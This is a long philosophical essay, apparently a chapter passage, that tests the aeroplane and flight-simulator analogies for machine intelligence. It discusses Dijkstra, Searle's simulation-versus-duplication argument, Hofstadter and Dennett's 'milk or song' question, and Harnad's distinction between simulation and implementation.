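There may be no such laws for intelligence. Banerjee warns that the comparison with flight may mislead because well-understood physical laws constrain flight, whereas intelligence is closely connected to goals, values and contexts. George gives a different reason for doubt. He thinks evolution gave our brains assumptions that happen to work well in this world, and that these assumptions make our brains efficient. If intelligence consists largely of such assumptions, a theory of it may be more like a long description of the world than like aerodynamics.

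Supporters of the analogy can answer that birds flew for millions of years without a theory, and that the Wright brothers flew in 1903 with an incomplete one. The brothers' gliders had disappointed them, so in 1901 they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift on model wings. They found that a figure engineers had used for over a century was much too high. They had good measurements, but the mathematical theory of lift was only just beginning, and observers did not need it to see that the brothers had left the ground.

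I think this reply works for ability but not for understanding. We don't need a theory of flight to tell whether something is flying, because we can look. If we couldn't look, we could still work it out with a good theory, as an engineer can calculate from the wings and engine of an aeroplane she has never seen fly whether it would. But we can't look to see whether something understands, and we don't have a theory that would let us work it out.

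### Whether submarines swim

In 1984 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that the question of whether machines can think is about as relevant as the question of whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, although aeroplanes propel themselves through air as birds do and submarines propel themselves through water as fish do. Russian speakers use a single verb, *plavat'*, for fish, swimmers and submarines. An English captain and a Russian captain who disagreed about whether submarines swim would still agree about everything submarines do.

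The first premise may be true only because of how English speakers use "fly", and they also say that a stone flew through a window. If so, the premise is a poor foundation for a conclusion about minds.

Linguists call an adjective subsective if it picks out some of the things that the noun applies to, as "red" does in "red car", and privative if it means that the noun doesn't apply, as "fake" does in "fake passport". *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a paper about AI and law, raises the question of which kind "artificial" is in "artificial intelligence", but deliberately leaves the whole phrase undefined. Usage may settle the question in time. Whitby notes Turing's observation that the meaning of words such as "thinking" can change as people's habits of speech do.

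Searle's critics can best reply by avoiding the disputed words. Aeroplanes carry people across oceans, and would do so even if English had no verb for it. Computers win at chess and prove theorems whether or not we call this intelligence. Stated this way, the analogy is about what machines can do.

However, Searle can also give up words like "intelligent" and still have a question to ask. Suppose a surgeon has given a patient a drug that stops her moving, and nobody is sure that the anaesthetic has worked. The hospital couldn't settle whether she is in pain by redefining the word "pain". Searle thought that whether a machine consciously understands anything is the same kind of question. Dijkstra's remark is a good answer to someone who insists on the word "intelligent", but it doesn't address questions of this kind.

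### Searle's own view of beer cans

Officially, Searle did not object to beer cans as a material, though the title of Yazdani and Whitby's paper suggests that he did. The blog post *searle on artificial intelligence ai* (2018) quotes a passage in which he calls it "a factual question" whether another material could duplicate the brain's causal powers, and lists beer cans among the candidates.

Searle could therefore use the aeroplane as an example himself. It is made of different materials from a bird, but it also has the power to push enough air downwards, which is what flight requires. No program could lift 350 tonnes by itself. An autopilot runs a program, but the wings and engines keep the aeroplane in the air.

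The critics' best answer, which Chalmers gave with his cake recipe, is that a running computer should be compared with the aeroplane, not with its blueprint. The philosopher Samir Chopra writes in his blog post *dont be a crabby patty about ai* (2014) that aeronautical engineers "physically instantiate abstract principles of flight" in aluminium and jet engines, and that one branch of AI tries to do the same for human thinking. A computer that steers a ship also physically embodies abstract principles, and it has the power to move the rudder.

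If intelligence is the ability to take in information and arrive at good decisions, the computer on the ship has the necessary powers, and they come from a program running on suitable equipment. If understanding needs some further power that brains have, the computer may lack it. Searle never identified that power. He was like someone who knows that birds stay in the air and stones don't, but has never heard of lift. Such a person might be right to doubt that a particular machine would fly, but he couldn't explain why it wouldn't.

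### A balloon, a stone, a glider and an ornithopter

The analogy has so far relied on aeroplanes, which suit it well. Other things that leave the ground are less convenient.

A hot-air balloon carried two men over Paris in 1783, 120 years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. It rose because it weighed less than the air it displaced. A balloon has no wings and drifts with the wind, so its speed through the air is close to zero and it generates almost no aerodynamic lift. Most people would still say the two men flew.

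If they did fly, then flying depends only on the result, and the general laws in the second premise are not needed. A machine could then count as intelligent because of its results alone, even if it worked on principles that have nothing in common with ours. But this reopens the dispute about whether results are what matter. If the balloon doesn't count because it works on the wrong principle, then a machine has to share the right principles with us to count as intelligent, and nobody knows what they are. A supporter of the analogy has to choose between results and principles, and I think the balloon is a good reason to choose results.

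Matching some of the results of flight is not enough to count as flying. A thrown stone can travel faster than a sparrow and clear a high wall, but it can only follow the path that the throw gave it. George describes a cartoon in which a researcher who ignores birds writes down a numerical goal for flight and ends up inventing the catapult. He adds that a catapult is extremely useful, and sometimes better than flying. His example from AI is a network that played the video game *Breakout* at what its makers called human level, but did much worse after changes that don't trouble people, even one as slight as a different brightness.

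Block's table of stored replies resembles the stone even more closely. Its programmers settle every answer before the conversation starts, just as the thrower settles the stone's path. The stone lacks control, the ability to respond to a gust of wind or a tree in the way. A behavioural definition of intelligence can similarly require a system to cope with situations its makers did not prepare it for. This rules out the stone without requiring feathers or consciousness.

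The learned bird in the parody dismisses gliding as a technical marvel that falls far short of real flight because a glider has no engine, though eagles and albatrosses glide for hours. A glider pilot stays up by circling in columns of air warmed by the sun, so the energy comes from outside the aircraft. The glider still flies, because it uses the rising air to go where the pilot wants. By analogy, a language model could be intelligent even though it draws everything it has from human writing, which some people give as a reason to deny that it is.

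The ornithopter, an aircraft with flapping wings, is the most birdlike of the four and has been the least successful at carrying people. In 2010 a University of Toronto team's ornithopter stayed up for 19.3 seconds on its pilot's muscle power, after a car had towed it into the air. Whitby thought it unimportant that nobody could build a practical one. Since a machine can flap like a bird and still not fly, likeness to the natural case is not sufficient for flight. It is not necessary either, and the same may well be true of intelligence. A program that copied the way people reason, including their mistakes and hesitations, could still be bad at chess.

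### Ability and understanding

The analogy works well when "intelligence" means an ability. Aeroplanes are a clear precedent for a machine doing what an animal does in a different way. This precedent undermines the argument that a machine can't really be solving a problem because it doesn't solve it as we do. People still have to test a given machine to find out how much ability it has.

The aeroplane argument is less convincing when applied to understanding, and it even creates a problem for strong AI, which also claims that the computer's program explains how people understand. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* uses aeroplanes to argue against explanations of this kind. We know how to build jets but not birds, yet nobody concludes that birds run on jet fuel. Someone who defends machine intelligence by saying that it needn't work like ours can't also assume that it explains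 how ours works.

Hayes and Ford could answer that artificial wings did teach people about real ones. This is true, because a gull's wing and a metal wing produce lift in the same way. But a jet engine taught nobody how a gull moves forward, because a gull does that by flapping its wings. Before a computer program can explain anything about human understanding, someone has to show that the two share a mechanism, as the two wings do.

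Hayes and Ford also defended the early inventors who copied birds. They wrote that when people knew almost nothing about how birds stay up, it made good sense to copy as much of the bird as possible, if only to find out which parts were essential. For all anyone knew, the beak kept it stable. The same reasoning applies to anyone who wants to build a machine that understands. We know a good deal about how to make machines that solve problems, so their designers have little reason to copy the brain cell by cell. But we know roughly as little about what makes a brain conscious of meaning as those inventors knew about flight. An engineer who wanted to reproduce that consciousness would have reason to copy a great deal of the brain, because nobody can yet say which parts are essential.

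## Whether a simulated mind is like simulated flight

Aeroplanes fly without being birds, which makes them a precedent for machines that really think without being human. Flight simulators seem an equally good precedent for machines that only appear to think. A pilot can practise an engine failure over the Atlantic in a simulator, with a tilting cabin, alarms and a view of the approaching sea, but the simulator never leaves the ground.

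### Fires that burn nothing

Near the end of his 1980 article, Searle pointed out that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to drench us. He could not see why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. A program could also go through the formal steps by which a cow makes milk or a leaf makes sugar without producing any milk or sugar.

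Searle called the mistake a confusion of simulation with duplication, meaning that it treats a representation of a process as the process happening again. He thought the mistake was the same for every mental state. People sometimes told him that getting a computer to fall in love would be very hard, but he thought love was no harder to simulate than anything else, since a simulation needs only the right input and output and a program in between.

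His argument can be put like this:

1. A computer simulation of a process reproduces only the form of the process, meaning the pattern of its steps.
2. Reproducing the form of a fire, a storm or milk production does not produce fire, rain or milk.
3. Thinking is like these processes.
4. So a simulation of thinking does not think.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, and it refutes the idea that a good enough simulation of anything is the thing itself. But it doesn't show that a simulation is *never* the thing itself. Similarly, the fact that ostriches and penguins can't fly is no reason to think that a robin can't. The argument therefore depends on the third premise. Still, given the examples, Searle's opponents have to explain why a simulated mind would be a mind when a simulated storm isn't a storm.

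### A thirsty computer

Searle defended the third premise in "The Myth of the Computer", his 1982 review of *The Mind's I* (1981) in The New York Review of Books. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had edited the anthology. Searle complained that none of its 27 pieces had the main aim of explaining how the brain works. He attributed the omission to the editors' conviction that the mind is "an abstract sort of thing", and thought this idea appealed partly because they wrote about "mind" and "consciousness" in general. So he used a particular mental state, thirst, as his example.

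According to Searle, the kidneys secrete renin, which leads to the production of angiotensin. This reaches the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, and sets off neuron firings that are a large part of the cause of thirst. A programmer could simulate the whole sequence on a PDP-10, a large computer of the time, and have the computer print "Boy, am I thirsty!" at the end. Searle asked whether anyone would have even the slightest reason to think that the computer was thirsty.

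Searle allowed that the PDP-10's electrical properties might happen to reproduce some of the brain's causal powers. To remove that possibility, he imagined running the program on a windmill-powered computer made of beer cans. The cans bang together wherever neurons would fire, and at the end one pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Searle stressed that, on the view he was attacking, the cans *must* be thirsty if they run the right program.

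Thirst is a convenient example for Searle because it normally involves a body that is short of water. Some readers will deny that the cans are thirsty simply because cans don't drink. But Searle's list of mental states also includes trying to solve mathematical puzzles and recalling the French word for "butterfly", and if the last can had "papillon" written on it, the machine would at least have produced the right word.

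### Sums and songs

Suppose a museum owns a broken pocket calculator from the 1970s, and a volunteer writes a program that simulates every circuit in it. A visitor enters 17 × 24, and the simulated display shows 408. The answer is real in a way that simulated rain is not, because the visitor could use it to work out how many tiles to buy.

In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, Hofstadter (1981) has three students argue about whether simulated thought is real thought. Pat, a biology student, says that a simulation is only a simulation. Sandy, a philosophy student, asks whether computers' calculations are therefore fake. Pat concedes that they are not exactly fake, since the answers are right, but says that a cash register only meshes its gears and understands nothing. Sandy replies that if calculating has to feel as it does to a schoolchild, then a program that really calculated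 would also have to make careless mistakes and doodle on its paper.

Sandy then adapts a remark of Dennett's to argue that a low-level description of a process doesn't show that nothing is happening at a higher level. If cash registers can't really calculate because they only spin their gears, then they can't really spin their gears either, because they only follow the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, people don't calculate, because their neurons merely fire.

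In 1980 Searle wrote that his adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality". He later denied that calculators literally add, but his earlier position was a better answer to the objection that a simulated calculation is a real calculation. He could accept that point and take it as evidence that calculating requires no mind. His opponents would then need an example of a clearly mental process whose simulation is also a real instance of it.

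Music is a similar case. A player piano works from a roll of punched paper, with nobody at the keys, and we don't say that it only simulates the tune. But the piano has to make a sound. A computer that only calculated how the air in a concert hall would vibrate would play no music until someone connected it to a loudspeaker.

### Milk or a song

According to Searle's review, Hofstadter and Dennett ask in their book, "Is mentality like milk or like a song?", and expect readers to answer "song". Milk must have a particular chemistry, whereas a song can exist as ink, grooves in a record or someone's whistling.

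Hofstadter and Dennett explain in their introduction why they think a mind could be like this. If someone destroyed a copy of "The Star-Spangled Banner" in the Library of Congress, the anthem would still exist. The Latin language and the game of bridge have histories and can change, although they have no mass or chemical composition. Their book opens with a woman stranded on Mars, who steps into a machine that takes her body apart and sends a blueprint of every molecule to Earth. A second machine there builds a body from new atoms, and she wonders whether she is still her daughter's mother.

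The story doesn't help much against Searle, though it may tell us something about personal identity. The woman who steps out on Earth has an ordinary working brain, so the machine has duplicated the first brain, and Searle would agree that she can think. Only the blueprint traveling through space resembles a song, and nobody supposes that the blueprint is thinking.

In Hofstadter's dialogue, Sandy gives a more direct argument. Several billion physically different brains all think, so what matters must be the abstract pattern and not the medium. This doesn't follow, because physically different things can share the relevant chemistry. Millions of cows are physically different and all produce milk, but milk is not an abstract pattern. Searle would say that brains, like cows, have the relevant chemistry in common.

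Searle's own answer was closer to "milk". He thought mental phenomena were as biological as digestion or the secretion of bile. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett remarked that Searle sometimes seemed to think of intentionality as "some marvelous fluid secreted by the brain". In a reply printed with the letter, Searle said that mental states were not juices and made his usual comparison with the liquidity of water.

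Liquidity is a better comparison for Searle's argument than milk. Water, mercury and olive oil are all liquids, so liquidity doesn't require any one chemistry, yet nobody can pour a simulated liquid into a glass. Similarly, birds and aeroplanes both fly, but flight simulators don't. A process may therefore be possible in many materials but not in a simulation. Evidence that minds don't have to be made of neurons would not be enough to show that a simulated mind thinks.

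### Which processes survive simulation

The examples on both sides rest on the same principle. A simulation of a process can be an instance of it if the process requires only the right organisation or the right handling of information. If the process also requires a physical effect, such as heat or lift, the simulation must produce that effect too.

Searle anticipated in 1980 the objection that simulating a mind is a special case because brains and computers both process information, whereas fires and rainstorms don't. He replied that computers process information only in a sense that also applies to rainstorms. A complete computational description of a process is also not enough to reproduce it. *Intentionality and Computationalism*, a defence of strong AI against Searle and Harnad, claims that computation can completely describe not only minds but also living things and even matter. If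 this is right, a computer can describe a storm as completely as it can a mind, but the simulated storm still won't make anything wet.

The principle sorts some familiar processes as follows:

| Process | What it requires | Whether a simulation does it |
|---|---|---|
| Digestion | Breaking down food | No |
| Addition | Getting sums from numbers by the rules of arithmetic | Yes |
| Chess | Choosing legal moves in reply to an opponent's | Yes |
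| Navigation | Working out a course, then keeping a vessel on it | Only the working out |
| Pain | Disputed | Disputed |
| Understanding a sentence | Disputed | Disputed |

Searle would reject the claim that simulated chess is real chess, since he thought Deep Blue wasn't really playing. But Deep Blue's moves counted in the match, whereas a simulated meal would not count as dinner.

A simulation also has to reproduce the right organisation. A chess tournament director might write a program that estimates how long the event will last by picking the winner of each game at random, with better odds for stronger players. This program simulates a chess tournament, but it contains no chess because it doesn't simulate the moves.

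Searle's own example of the stock market complicates the question further. In his 1990 address, he accepted that a computer could simulate the brain in the same sense as it could simulate the weather or the New York stock market. Exchanges use programs to match buyers with sellers, and shares change hands when a match is found. If a business school ran a copy of the same program with play money, its computer would go through the same steps, but no student would own any shares afterwards. A trade requires laws and agreements outside the computer as well as the right organisation inside it. If externalists are right that meaning depends on causes and history, understanding a sentence may be more like a trade than like milk or a song.

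### Pain and understanding

A computationalist would say that a complete simulation of a brain in pain performs the same computations as the brain, so it is in pain too. Searle would say that the simulation only represents the processes that cause the pain. Both sides can use the principle consistently because it doesn't specify what pain requires.

Our reactions to existing simulations can't settle the matter either. Medical students practise on programs that simulate patients, and nobody treats the program for pain when the simulated patient reports it. But such a program may contain little more than a list of symptoms and replies, much as the tournament program contained only results. Our reaction to it doesn't tell us what a simulation of a whole brain would feel, if it felt anything.

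Understanding a sentence raises the same problem. Someone who understands "The dog is under the table" can say where the dog is and conclude that the table is above it. If understanding is only a matter of making such connections, then simulated understanding is understanding, just as simulated addition is addition. If the sentence also has to mean something to whoever understands it, as Searle thought, then making the connections isn't enough. He based this view on the Chinese Room and the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Simulated fires and storms give that claim no independent support, because a reader has to accept something like it before grouping understanding with fires. The comparison with songs gives the other side no independent support either.

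Dennett asked which effect a simulated mind would lack, as a simulated fire lacks heat and simulated lactation lacks milk. In a 1982 letter in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that Searle had admitted in conversation that a program could in principle control all of a human body's activities. Anything such a body still lacked would make no difference to what it did, including what it said about its feelings. Dennett thought that if the missing effects were physical, outsiders must be able to detect them somehow, and if they weren't, Searle was a dualist.

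Searle replied that the missing effects were conscious states such as thirst, which he considered real physical features of the brain. He saw nothing strange in two systems behaving alike when only one has a mind. Similarly, a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed, though they work on different principles.

An electric locomotive can pull a train as a steam locomotive does, but without burning coal. This comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks behaviour alone shows whether something has a mind. But a mechanic can open both locomotives and find a boiler in only one, while a neuroscientist who found neurons in a human's head and chips in a robot's would have no instrument to show that only the neurons were producing thirst. The electric locomotive also really pulls the train, so both the human and the robot think if thinking is like pulling,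 but only the human does if it is like burning coal.

### Harnad's aeroplane

In *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Harnad (1989) used aeroplanes to explain what a simulation can and can't do. Suppose people had invented computers before aeroplanes. Engineers could have put everything they knew about lift and drag into a program and tested simulated designs until one worked. Suppose they then built the first real aeroplane to that design, and it flew. Simulating flight still wouldn't be flying, but the simulation would have contained all the principles the engineers needed to make something fly.

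Harnad drew the same distinction for minds. He agreed with Searle that a simulation of understanding Chinese doesn't understand Chinese, any more than a simulated plane flies. But he thought a machine built on the principles of a successful simulation would understand. He called this machine an "implementation", meaning a physical device with the right parts, not a computer running the program. He complained that Searle treated simulation as superficial imitation when it was a powerful way to discover causes. This is a little unfair to Searle, who in the same year as his review expressed enthusiasm for using computers to study the mind.

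Harnad's simpler example is a thermostat. A program can simulate one by comparing a number that stands for the temperature with another number, then printing 1 for "turn on the furnace" or 0 for "leave it off". The program won't warm a house. A real system needs a thermometer and a furnace, which no program can replace. But a computer can do the comparing in the real system just as it does in the simulation.

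Harnad thought that minds might resemble the thermostat in this respect. Flying doesn't normally involve computation, so computing is only a way to study it, whereas thinking may well consist partly of computation. If it does, some steps in a simulated mind would be real steps of thinking. Harnad left the question of how many to future research, but he guessed that a machine with a mind would also need sensors and other parts that don't work by manipulating symbols. Searle was not persuaded, and wrote in *The Failures of Computationalism* (1993) that he and Harnad agreed on little except that the Chinese Room refuted strong AI.

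### When the aircraft is real

Harnad noted one exception to his claim about flying, an aircraft that relies on a computer. The X-29, an experimental American jet that first flew in 1984, was so unstable that no pilot could have kept it in the air unaided. Its computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second.

Engineers can test a flight computer on the ground by connecting it to a simulated aircraft. The computer receives numbers for speed and height and sends back commands to move the elevators, just as it would in the air. If the engineers install the same computer in a real aircraft, the program doesn't change, but its commands now move real elevators and keep the aircraft level. The flight was simulated in the first case and real in the second, but the computer calculated the right commands in both.

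Dennett made this point about control in general in his letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that a program with the right connections really controls an oil refinery rather than simulating control of it. Control also depends on speed, unlike arithmetic. A program that takes a week to add some numbers has still added them, but Dennett's *Fast Thinking* describes missile-defence software that is correct in every detail and runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything.

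A program that acts on the world therefore can't be dismissed as only a simulation. If a robot runs Searle's thirst program, crosses the kitchen and fills a glass from the tap, the walk and the water are as real as they would be for a person. Searle could accept this and still deny that the robot wanted a drink. To refute him, his opponents would need a reason to think that wanting a drink is a matter of organisation or control, and the robot's filling the glass doesn't show that it is.
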